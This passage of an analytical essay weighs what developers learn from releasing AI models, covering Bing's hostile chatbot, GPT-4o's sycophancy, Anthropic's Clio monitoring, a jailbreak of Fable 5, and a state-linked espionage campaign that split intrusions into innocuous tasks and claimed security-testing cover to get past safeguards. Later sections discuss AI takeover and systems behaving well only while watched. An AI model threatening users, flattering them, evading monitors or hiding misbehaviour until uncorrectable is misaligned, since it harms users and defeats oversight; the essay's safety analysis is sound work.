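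If long conversations caused the trouble, Microsoft could have found it without a public release. Microsoft reported that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages and about 1% had 50 or more, so between 1% and 10% were long enough for the trouble to start. If 300 people had each held ten ordinary conversations, at least 30 would have been that long. A tester paid to argue with the chatbot for two hours, much as Roose did, could also have found the problem.

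Months before the global preview of the new Bing, a user in India may have discovered that Microsoft's chatbot could turn rude. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, described a post that Deepa Gupta left on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022. Gupta reported that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had become rude when he compared it to a robot. When he warned that he might report it, it answered that nobody would listen to him or believe him. Mollman could not confirm that the exchange was genuine, but Microsoft acknowledged that it had been testing a chat feature called Sydney in India since late 2020 and had used what it learned there for the new Bing. Ben Schmidt, a data specialist who spotted the post, remarked that the Microsoft representative who answered it had no idea what was going on. If Gupta's account is accurate, the trial in India had already exposed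 the failure, and the global preview mainly made Microsoft pay attention.

By late February 2023 the preview had grown to a million testers, according to a Microsoft executive in an NPR report carried by the public radio station WFAE (2023). Bing therefore reached Amodei's number only after the discovery. The executive also said that Microsoft had "absolutely" expected to find a handful of scenarios where things went wrong. This is consistent with Scott's remark if the company expected some failures but not this one. Microsoft quickly limited people to five exchanges per session and 50 a day.

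The Copilot case, from February 2024, is a better example of a prompt that a test team would have struggled to think of. According to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, a Reddit user asked Microsoft's chatbot whether he could still call it Copilot, because he disliked its new name, SupremacyAGI, and the legal requirement to worship it. There was no such name or requirement. The chatbot played along, telling people who tried the prompt that it was their master and threatening some of them with torture. Microsoft blocked the prompt within days.

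Language models first learn to continue any text as its author might, so a question written as if to a tyrant can prompt a tyrannical answer. Developers then train the model to stay in the role of a helpful assistant, but this training sometimes fails. Microsoft knew this by 2024. It had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users prompted it to write racist messages, and Bing's chatbot had made threats in 2023. The Reddit user found a new way to trigger a known weakness. A few hundred testers might never have typed his question, though they could well have found another that worked.

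Other companies have also learned about failures from their users. Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after users found it producing authoritative-sounding text, with citations, on the benefits of eating glass. Large groups of users are well suited to finding failures this obvious.

### New uses

OpenAI's 2022 account (Brundage et al.) contains the strongest evidence that wide access can teach a developer something it would not learn from invited testers. Before releasing GPT-3, OpenAI worked with outside experts on influence operations, which are organised campaigns to sway public opinion, and built its rules and monitoring around risks of that kind. It then caught hundreds of people and groups misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, such as spamming people about dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had foreseen some of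 these misuses but had not expected them to be so common.

OpenAI learned which harmful things people wanted to do, and how often. None of them needed a new ability. People who sell fake cures don't usually volunteer as testers, so a trial with a few hundred vetted users would have missed much of this misuse.

Most of this misuse probably took place while the API still had a waiting list, so it doesn't show that access had to be open to everyone. One lesson came from a pilot with only a small number of customers. OpenAI had limited the length of GPT-3's answers because it expected propagandists to want long articles, but the pilot showed that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts boosting misleading content might be the greater danger.

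OpenAI found that academic tests often did not reflect the misuse it was seeing, so it developed new measures of toxic language and new software for detecting forbidden content. It used both to clean up the data for later models. Its claim to have learned "far more than would have been possible through research alone" is harder to assess, because the company gave no figures beyond "hundreds of actors" and said only that it was exploring ways to share statistics on incidents.

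The photo craze of April 2025 also involved a known ability. On 16 April OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons at length before answering and can examine images as it does so. By the next day people on X were uploading holiday photos and restaurant menus to see whether it could identify the location. TechCrunch's *The latest viral ChatGPT trend is doing reverse location search from photos* (2025) pointed out that few safeguards seemed to prevent people from finding out where a stranger had been, and that OpenAI's safety report for o3 did not address this.

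OpenAI may have known about the ability despite the omission. Within hours it sent TechCrunch a statement that listed "identifying locations in emergency response" among the benefits of o3. *ChatGPT can guess the location of photos*, an article on the Brazilian technology site Manual do Usuário, traced the craze to an example in OpenAI's own announcement. TechCrunch had also found o3 not much better at the task than GPT-4o, an earlier model, so the skill predated o3. The public showed how many people wanted to use it and how few obstacles they faced.

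Skilled users then worked out how good o3 was at locating photos. Willison (2025), in *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, chose a photo without obvious landmarks and switched off ChatGPT's memory so that the model could not draw on his earlier conversations. Two days later he reported a more thorough test by Sam Patterson, a strong player of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing where pictures were taken. Patterson made the better guess in three of five rounds, but o3 won narrowly on points because its two winning guesses were so close to the true locations. Patterson also planted false coordinates in some of the image files. The model detected that they pointed to suburban Bangkok, while the picture showed coffee country in the Andes.

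### Who made the discoveries

Skilled hobbyists made three of the seven discoveries, and those three are the only new abilities in the table. Bing's early testers, a mixed group, exposed its hostility, though Gupta may have reported it first. OpenAI's staff discovered the misuse of GPT-3 by watching what customers did. The other two discoveries, the Copilot prompt and the photo craze, came from ordinary users, though the anonymous person on Reddit may have been an expert. Seven cases are too few for a percentage, but no clearly ordinary user in the table found an ability that the developer had missed.

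A developer that admits only a few hundred skilled people has to know whom to invite. In 2020, OpenAI could have listed programmers and chess players as useful testers, but it would have been less likely to think of people who were playing a fantasy game and wanted to see whether one of its characters could do sums. Open access lets such people try the model without being invited, which is a better argument for it than the number of users it brings.

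The speed of these discoveries suggests that a modest group of people with varied interests would have had a good chance of making them too. Slatton needed less than a day, because he had already written code to test GPT-4. The Bing testers needed about a week, and the hobbyists who worked on GPT-3's arithmetic needed no more than two months. Something that a handful of people find that quickly is probably not very rare. The misuse of GPT-3 is the clearest exception, because OpenAI could learn about it only from people who meant to misuse the model.

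### What the list leaves out

The table is a poor guide to how well release works, because all seven cases are discoveries that somebody reported, and most are ones that a supporter of early release would choose. It omits abilities that nobody has found and abilities that one person found and kept quiet about. A list made in June 2020 would have left out step-by-step arithmetic, although GPT-3 could already do it.

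Discoveries that developers made before release are mostly missing too. Amodei mentioned GPT-3's abilities in Italian and Python only in passing, while telling a story about a tweet. A developer may have no reason to announce an ability it finds in its own tests, and journalists have little reason to write about a problem that the developer fixed before release. The table would look the same whether users had made nearly all the important discoveries or only a tenth of them. It shows that people discover things after release, but not that they discover most things that way, or that release works better than other methods.

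The table also contains no evidence that a model lacks an ability, which is often what a developer most needs to know. CSET describes a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups of researchers, some with a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks. The models of the time did not seem to help. It took almost a year after the release of GPT-4 to design and run this kind of trial. Users' posts could not have replaced it, because a person who fails to get help from a model may have asked badly.

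Developers could produce better evidence by borrowing another method from ecologists, who estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and checking what share of the next catch is marked. Suppose that testers list 40 surprising behaviours before release, and that users later report 30, including 20 already on the testers' list. The testers found two thirds of what users found. If they also found two thirds of all the surprising behaviours, there are about 60 in total. Testers and users together have found 50, so about ten remain undiscovered. This is probably an underestimate, because both groups tend to find the most obvious behaviours, which inflates the overlap.

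The method works only if the developer dates its list before release and publishes it afterwards, or at least shows it to somebody outside the company. None of the seven cases includes such a list. The closest is Amodei's recollection of GPT-3, in which OpenAI found two abilities itself and learned about a third from a user. There was no overlap, and no estimate can be made from these numbers.

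## Does the developer notice, and how soon?

A discovery helps a developer only if the developer hears about it, which is the third premise of the argument for public release. A developer can miss a problem even when somebody complains in writing. If Deepa Gupta's post from India was genuine, Microsoft had his complaint more than two months before journalists met the same rudeness. Until the developer notices, other people can keep using the flaw or running into it.

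### From first use to fix

A discovery goes through several steps. Somebody uses an ability for the first time, and somebody, perhaps another person, notices that it is unusual or harmful. A report reaches the developer, whose staff confirm it and then fix the problem or restrict access. After the detection delay comes the response delay, which runs from when the developer learns of the ability until a fix takes effect, and so includes the time staff spend checking the report. If people misuse the ability at a steady rate,

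expected harmful uses before correction = rate × (detection delay + response delay)

Suppose people misuse an ability five times a day, the developer learns of it after 20 days, and a fix takes three more. The expected number of harmful uses is 5 × (20 + 3), or 115. Fixing the problem in half the time would prevent seven or eight of them, while noticing it in half the time would prevent 50.

Misuse may also spread as people share a method. If it starts at five uses a day and doubles every week, more than 400 harmful uses occur in the same 23 days. Over a quarter of them come in the last three days, after the developer has learned of the problem, so a quick response matters more when misuse is growing.

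Developers also tend to detect frequent misuse sooner, because people have more chances to notice it. Suppose each harmful use has a chance q of producing a report that reaches the developer. On average, the first report comes after 1/q uses, however quickly they occur, so only raising q reduces the number of harmful uses before that report. If q is one in a hundred, the developer hears after about 100 uses, which takes 20 days at five uses a day and two days at 50 a day. The faster rate does its extra damage during the response, when 150 harmful uses occur in three days instead of 15.

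### How developers look for trouble

Developers can raise q by searching their own records. Anthropic built a tool called Clio that lets staff look for patterns in conversations with Claude without having to read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024).

1. A language model summarises some aspect of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and sorts them into groups called clusters.
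3. A model reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and a description.
4. Software arranges the clusters, of which there may be thousands, under broader headings.
5. An analyst browses the result on a map and can colour the clusters by size, growth or how worrying they seem.

To protect privacy, Clio normally discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives a minimum of 50 chats as an example. Such a minimum would also exclude most discoveries in their first days. Anthropic removes it for safety investigations, in which a few authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts.

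In the main test of Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a developer can afford to look through a great deal of use. But sorting conversations into common topics is easier than finding something strange, and a tool could score 94% while missing every conversation on a rare topic. Tamkin and colleagues warned that Clio may group rare topics badly and is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

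Clio works best when many people, or many accounts belonging to one person, do the same thing. It revealed a network of automated accounts that asked Claude for search-engine keywords, all on one topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, so someone reading them one at a time would have found nothing wrong. The researchers also used Clio to check the filters that flag harmful conversations. In one cluster of unrestrained fictional role play, the filters had flagged only 31% of conversations. In another cluster, they had wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

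Anthropic also used Clio to look for unforeseen problems in October 2024, after releasing a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer's desktop. Tamkin and colleagues reported that staff refined their safeguards and acted against some accounts as a result. The discoveries they described were all about how people used Claude, and none was an ability that the company had been unaware of. This may be because Clio mostly groups conversations by what people request. If a model gave an unexpectedly expert answer to an ordinary chemistry question, Clio would probably group the conversation with other chemistry questions. An analyst could have Clio summarise the answers instead, but would need some reason to think of doing so.

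Human investigators follow up suspicious accounts. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that its automated safeguards and Threat Intelligence team had identified as breaking its rules on cyber misuse. These methods find some misuse, but the share is unknown because nobody knows how many accounts escaped detection.

Developers also invite outsiders to report problems. Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay people who report security flaws. In June 2026 Anthropic announced a programme on HackerOne, a platform for such reports, where researchers could submit jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). Such programmes give skilled people a reason to report problems, but only the kinds the developer has asked for, and some finds are worth more to a criminal than any reward.

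Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who claimed to have received legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. The attacker also appeared to read other people's bounty reports to learn about targets. These bounties were for ordinary software flaws, but a person who finds ways around a model's safeguards could similarly report one method and keep another secret.

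### What developers cannot see

None of these searches works on models with open weights, and developers have gaps in their records of hosted models too. Some business customers insist that a developer keep none of their data, and Clio leaves out organisations with such agreements. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customer data to be kept for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks, a change that it said had real drawbacks with customers. Thirty days would be enough to trace the misuse in the invented example back to its first use, but if nobody noticed for two months, the earliest records would be gone.

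Even complete records may not help if harmful use looks ordinary. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it called GTG-1002 and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers had used Claude Code, a version of Claude for programming, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a handful. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

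The attackers' software divided each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and handed them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. Anthropic eventually noticed because the activity was sustained. It then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and warning victims where it thought this appropriate.

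Anthropic told the public about the campaign on 13 November, about two months after detecting it. It did not say when the first attack happened, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took, even though this is one of the best-documented cases of AI misuse. Anthropic had expected models to get better at hacking, but it was struck by how quickly they had done so at scale, and it improved its filters in response.

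The method spread despite this knowledge. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that every class of attacker it had investigated was now using the method, and that anyone could download software that reproduced much of it. One group it described stole the keys that companies use to pay for access to AI models. An attacker used one stolen key for roughly three weeks to target other organisations. Activity under a stolen key appears to come from the customer who owns the key, so misuse is harder to recognise.

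Three weeks is a long time for such an attacker. In one break-in, the same criminal network began stealing data in bulk only hours after first gaining access. In another, it used a single stolen credential to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A developer that took three days to confirm and act on a report would be quick by most standards, but still too late to prevent the theft.

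Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models during the period, and it credits the models' safeguards. That may be right, but attackers could also be hiding better when they use the newest models. We can't tell which explanation is correct from records of detected misuse.

### What happens after the developer knows

Developers need a plan for problems they discover after release. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, adapted one from how companies respond to computer break-ins. Its four stages are preparing, monitoring, carrying out a correction, and recovering from the incident. Corrections include blocking certain users, limiting how often people can use the model, filtering its answers or removing features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down.

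These measures assume that the developer still controls access, and O'Brien and colleagues described them as "largely unenforceable" for open models. They also warned that customers may come to depend on a model, which makes it harder to withdraw, and that a company that withdraws a model as a precaution may fall behind less careful competitors. In one of their imagined incidents, a company raises the hourly usage limit on its model, people build agents with it, and journalists reveal that some of these agents are working to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit under its existing plan, but needs several months before it can raise the limit again. The company's own monitoring does not discover the problem, and how quickly the company responds depends on how well it prepared.

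OpenAI noticed a problem much faster in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made it clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI reduced the problem by changing the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

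The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users had the old version back by Tuesday and that Altman expected paying users to get it later that day. OpenAI therefore took about three days to notice the problem and about two more to fully correct it. It helped that the change affected ordinary conversations with huge numbers of people, many of whom could recognise flattery, and that OpenAI had an older model to go back to.

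Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the release process included no test for it. The automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reactions, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

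The A/B test is a problem for the claim that more users mean more discovery. People tend to like flattery, and the measurements showed that participants liked the sycophantic model they were using. One change in the update was to reward the model during training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. A larger trial with the same measurements would have shown OpenAI more precisely how much people liked the model, but it wouldn't have helped OpenAI understand what was wrong with it.

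OpenAI also learned from public use how many people now came to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which made sycophancy more dangerous than a year earlier. The company wrote that it had not fully recognised this. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good, and to try some updates first on volunteers. Most of these changes improve testing before release. OpenAI could have made them without the episode, though it probably would not have made them as soon.

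Elon Musk's company xAI could easily see the harm its chatbot Grok caused in the winter of 2025–26. Users of the social network X asked Grok to undress women in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and announced further restrictions the following week.

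If the estimate is right, Grok produced more than 270,000 such images a day, so a single day's delay mattered a great deal. Almost none of the delay can have been spent discovering the problem, since anyone on X could see the images. The harm was also foreseeable, because apps that make fake nude pictures had been causing trouble for years and a tester could have found the problem with one photograph. The case is therefore an example of a slow response, but it is no evidence that public release finds things that tests miss.

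A discovery made after release led to the suspension of Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 with safeguards meant to stop people using it for hacking. Before the launch, the company's staff, government bodies and outside firms had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Within three days of the release, the US government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around the safeguards. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

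On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small number of trusted partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that, according to a source at Anthropic, officials telephoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. A formal letter followed in the early evening, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable. O'Brien and colleagues' list of corrections includes blocking only some users, but this requires knowing who they are. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it blocked everyone.

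Whether the discovery justified this is disputed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method had revealed only routine defensive work. In the company's tests, many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the company had refused to fix the jailbreak (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, 2026). Amazon reportedly told Anthropic about its findings first (ITPro, *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*), but the exact date is unclear, so it is hard to judge how promptly Anthropic reacted.

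The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after about 18 days offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Cutting off access had taken hours, but agreeing on how serious the problem was and building a narrower fix took most of three weeks.

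Anthropic said the industry had no common way to rate a jailbreak. It proposed scoring each one on how much it lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Such a scale could shorten the confirmation step, which the formula does not separate from the rest of the response delay.

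If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon found a hole in the safeguards rather than an unknown ability. Still, thousands of hours of testing had missed it. But the finders were specialists at a company already in Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving trusted partners early access to its models for cyber defence, so the case provides little evidence about what a large public adds.

### The comparison with medicines

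Regulators have far more experience with drugs than with AI models, and some of a drug's dangers also become known only after release. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010*. They counted a safety event whenever a drug left the market for safety reasons, received a new boxed warning (the most serious kind on an American label) or became the subject of a safety announcement from the regulator. Seventy-one of the drugs (32%) had at least one such event, and the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

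All these drugs had passed clinical trials, which are longer and more formal than most tests of AI models. Trials miss side effects for much the same reasons that testers miss behaviours. By the rule of three, if nobody in a trial of 1,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the trial rules out only rates above about 3 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, up to 3,000 could suffer it. Patients outside trials may also be older, have other illnesses or take other medicines, just as users write prompts that no tester would. The drug figures therefore support the claim that testing before release is incomplete, even when a regulator demands a lot of it.

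The drug figures are a poor guide to how long discovery takes for AI. The developer of a hosted model can search yesterday's conversations, whereas a drug company can't watch patients take its pills. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery in days. The 4.2 years also include the time regulators spent weighing the evidence before they acted. But a drug stays the same for decades, so evidence has time to accumulate. A delay of 4.2 years is slightly longer than ChatGPT had existed by the end of November 2026, and OpenAI had replaced its original model long before then. Evidence of gradual harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, may therefore arrive after the model is no longer in use.

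People also have more reason to report a drug's side effects than a model's misuse. Patients who fall ill usually want their doctors to find out why, and American law requires manufacturers to pass on reports of side effects. Comparable duties for AI developers are newer and narrower. Someone who uses a model to commit fraud wants to hide it. The victim knows about the loss but probably doesn't know that a model was involved, let alone which one, so has no reason to tell its developer.

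## When does discovery after release come too late?

The formula for harmful uses before correction treats each use as about equally damaging. That is reasonable for fraud, where the hundredth victim loses roughly as much as the first, but it makes little sense for an ability whose first serious use could kill a great many people. Once that has happened, a developer that notices within two days has done hardly better than one that takes twenty.

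The main objection to gradual release concerns abilities like this. It has four premises.

1. Some abilities are dangerous on first use.
2. A model may have such an ability without its developer knowing.
3. Release puts the ability within reach of somebody who will use it, or gives the system itself a chance to act on it.
4. Nothing reveals the ability before its first serious use.

If all four are true of some model, the event that reveals the ability is the harm itself.

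Harm can be irreversible for different reasons. A single misuse may be enough, as with a virus that keeps spreading on its own. The developer may be unable to withdraw the release, as with open weights. Or the system may behave well until nobody can correct it.

### Why trial and error can fail

Two decades before ChatGPT, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error is unworkable for existential risks, because they leave no opportunity to learn from errors. He defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. People could learn to live with poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics by trial and error because these have happened many times and somebody always survived to learn from them.

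Taken literally, Bostrom's argument covers only the very worst outcomes. A pandemic that killed ten million people would leave plenty of others to learn from it. He would class it as "endurable", which he was careful to say does not mean acceptable. Critics of early release need only the weaker claim that the harm involved in learning some lessons far outweighs their value.

Bostrom also judged risk by what people know at the time, even if the harm later turns out to have been impossible. Some scientists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. We now know it could not have, but Bostrom still counted the first test as an existential risk because decisions have to rest on the best available estimate. By the same reasoning, a developer may have been reckless to release a model that turned out to be harmless.

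In a 2025 statement, OpenAI treated its early decision to withhold GPT-2 as a product of outdated thinking. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025) that the worries look silly only in hindsight, because nobody knew at the time what the full model would make possible. He feared that OpenAI had learned the wrong lesson. He argued that a developer will respond too late if it treats past success as a guarantee and refuses to respond "too early" to rapid growth in abilities.

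Mowshowitz's wider complaint was that OpenAI assumed AI would remain a tool under human direction, that property and other foundations of economic life would survive, and that progress would come without sudden breaks. He doubted all three assumptions. He thought GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 might each have been a sudden break, and he expected the most important ones still to come, probably when safety methods stop working just as failures become more dangerous.

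Even so, he supported iterative deployment for the models of early 2025, subject to precautions, as long as the developer used it partly "to figure out when to stop". To do that, the developer has to know what observation would make it stop, as well as watch what users do. The objection above is about cases where no such observation comes in time.

One of Bostrom's examples shows that the fourth premise can fail. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice, for pest control, accidentally created a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. The result was unforeseen and deadly, but it harmed no people because the virus does not affect humans and the researchers discovered it in an experiment. Bostrom was alarmed that they quickly published the work, even though a similar change was suspected of making human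 smallpox deadlier.

### When one misuse is enough

Some abilities can cause serious harm with a single use. The usual example is helping an attacker make a virus that spreads between people. Closing the attacker's account afterwards does not stop the virus. The developer therefore needs to know the chance of at least one serious use before it can correct the problem, rather than the expected number of such uses.

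Suppose serious uses come at random, at a steady average rate. Divide the whole delay, from first availability to a working fix, into a large number n of short intervals. The chance of a serious use in any one interval is rate × delay / n, so the chance of none at all is (1 − rate × delay / n)^n. As n grows, this approaches e^(−rate × delay), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one serious use is therefore

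1 − e^(−rate × delay)

If serious uses occur on average once every 20 days, the invented delay of 23 days from the earlier example gives a 68% chance of at least one before correction. Halving the delay lowers that chance only to 44%. To bring it down to 5%, the developer would have to notice and fix the problem within about a day. That is faster than OpenAI managed with GPT-4o's flattery, even though huge numbers of people could see that problem.

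One serious use every 20 days would be an extraordinarily high rate for anything like a pandemic. At one every ten years, the chance of at least one in 23 days is 0.6%. But both figures assume that something other than the disaster alerts the developer. If nothing does, the developer won't find out until the first serious use, and the chance of one depends on how long the model stays available.

Whether a warning comes first depends partly on who finds the ability. Let m be the share of users who are malicious, and suppose each of them searches k times as hard as an ordinary user. The chance that the first finder is malicious is their share of all the searching:

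m × k / (m × k + 1 − m)

If one user in 1,000 is malicious and searches 100 times as hard as the others, the chance that a malicious user finds the ability first is about 9%. Ten times as many users will find the ability about ten times as fast, but that chance will stay the same.

The 9% figure also depends on every harmless user who finds the ability recognising and reporting it. If only one in ten does, the chance that a malicious user finds the ability before the first report rises to 50%.

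| Malicious share of users | Their effort compared with others | Harmless finders who report | Chance a malicious finder comes before the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 times | All | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 times | 1 in 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 times | All | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 times | All | 9% |

The last row might describe a government laboratory with a staff and a budget. Such attackers are very rare among users, but their effort can make up for their small numbers. Vetting changes the values in the first column, so even an imperfect check on who gets access can matter more than a large number of testers.

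Someone who discovers an ability and means no harm may still do damage by posting it online before the developer has had time to react. The people who taught GPT-3 arithmetic posted their discovery, for example. An attacker, however, needs time to turn an answer into a weapon. If that takes months, the developer may find the conversation in its records and alert the authorities, though suspending the account would not remove what the attacker has already learned.

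### When nobody can undo the release

The delay ends for a hosted model when the developer restricts access, but it never fully ends for open weights because people keep their copies. If there were one serious use every ten years on average, the chance of at least one would be 0.6% over 23 days and 63% over ten years. The real rate would change over that time. It might fall as defences improve and people move to newer models, or rise as people train their copies further and build better tools around them.

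Mowshowitz therefore distinguished between open and closed iterative deployment. He thought developers could responsibly release closed models much more aggressively, because they have better options if something goes wrong. In his view, the point of going step by step is to test whether a model is harmless while the developer can still switch it off.

A developer of open models can still release a small model first and learn from it before publishing a larger one. But the developer can't change the copies of the small model that people already have. Each release has to be safe enough to be permanent, so the developer needs most of its evidence of safety beforehand.

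Keeping a model on the developer's machines gives only partial protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not believe that such states were prioritizing this. A thief could steal even a model that the developer had never offered to anyone, so the risk limits how much safety a developer can gain by delaying release, and is a reason for caution about building and storing such a model at all.

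Some effects of a release persist even if the developer withdraws the model. Mowshowitz argued that ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off an enormous rush of money and attention toward language models. Switching it off a month later would not have reversed that. OpenAI's case for learning from releases leaves out this drawback, although it has little to do with undiscovered abilities.

### When the system behaves well until it is too late

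In the examples so far, a person misuses the model. A system might also cause harm itself by pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Making a system pursue the intended aims is called alignment, and developers currently check their progress largely by watching how the system behaves.

Engineers normally try a design, see what breaks, and repeat until it works. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) argued that if this process works for AI, humanity will probably be fine. Most fatal cases would then be ones where it fails, so he advised people who want to prevent catastrophe to concentrate on those. His argument does not by itself show that the process is likely to fail.

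Wentworth's simplest example is a software executive who rewards programmers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop their software from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves but the customers are no better off. He thought that training a model on people's approval of its answers does much the same. It fixes some problems and makes the rest harder to see, because the model is rewarded whenever a person overlooks a mistake.

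GPT-4o's flattery fits this description in part. OpenAI had rewarded answers that users liked, and the numbers from its trial with a small share of users were encouraging. But users and staff recognised the problem within days of the full release. Training on approval evidently hides some faults but not others, so how well the loop works is a matter of degree.

A more extreme case is a system that behaves well because it is too weak to gain by behaving badly. This is a central theme of Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He and Nate Soares, the president of the research institute MIRI, set it out in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their online supplement divides the problem into Before, when the AI is not capable enough to kill everyone or resist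 correction, and After, when it could do so if it preferred to. Researchers have to align the system Before, but their work has to hold up After, in conditions they could not test.

Yudkowsky calls the crossing the first critical try. A reader of his post *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) defined a try as critical if making it is likely to prevent any further tries. Another reader compared the problem with the loss of two spacecraft. Viking became uncontrollable as soon as its only channel for corrections failed. On Mars Observer, vapour built up for 11 months, and the engineers could not correct the problem because no sensor detected it.

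Several researchers have objected that this underrates experience with earlier systems. In remarks quoted in the same discussion, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accused Yudkowsky of sliding between two claims, that people must succeed on the first critical try and that they can learn nothing before it. Joe Carlsmith, another writer on AI risk, pointed out that people can still learn from failures that do not end the world. Yudkowsky had granted in 2022 that weaker systems can provide all sorts of information. One of his defenders compared the dispute to asking whether an artist will earn enough from selling paintings to pay the rent, since both sides agree that earlier systems teach people something and disagree about whether it will be enough.

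Nobody has the numbers to settle that question. A review of the book in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, judged its central thesis unproven, partly because so much depends on what happens before the first superhuman system. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, considers whether developers could start with a fairly powerful AI that usually accepts correction and work carefully towards one that always does. Its author thinks this possibility is worth exploring, but that trying to build a superintelligence this way would still be reckless and would probably fail.

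A system might also reveal early that it is dangerous. *A Non-Review* mentions an AI that attempts a takeover with only a 10% chance of success, because it expects more powerful AIs to come later. A failed attempt would warn people, but a developer that relies on such a warning has to assume that the system will act before it is likely to win. The next section considers whether milder warnings usually arrive first.

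To behave well only under observation, a system would need to be able to tell when people are testing it. Anthropic reported significant rates of such awareness in Mythos 5, and found that this awareness did not always appear in the model's written reasoning. This does not show that Mythos 5 was hiding anything, but it makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic also found that awareness of being graded was lower in deployment settings, which favours observing models in real use. That advantage would disappear if a system also behaved well in real use for as long as people could correct it.

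### From an ability to a catastrophe

Even if a model can explain how to make a virus, the virus will not exist until somebody who wants to cause a pandemic gets past the developer's safeguards, obtains materials and equipment, and carries out difficult laboratory work without attracting attention. The first premise of the objection is therefore easier to accept for the virus itself than for a model's explanation of how to make it.

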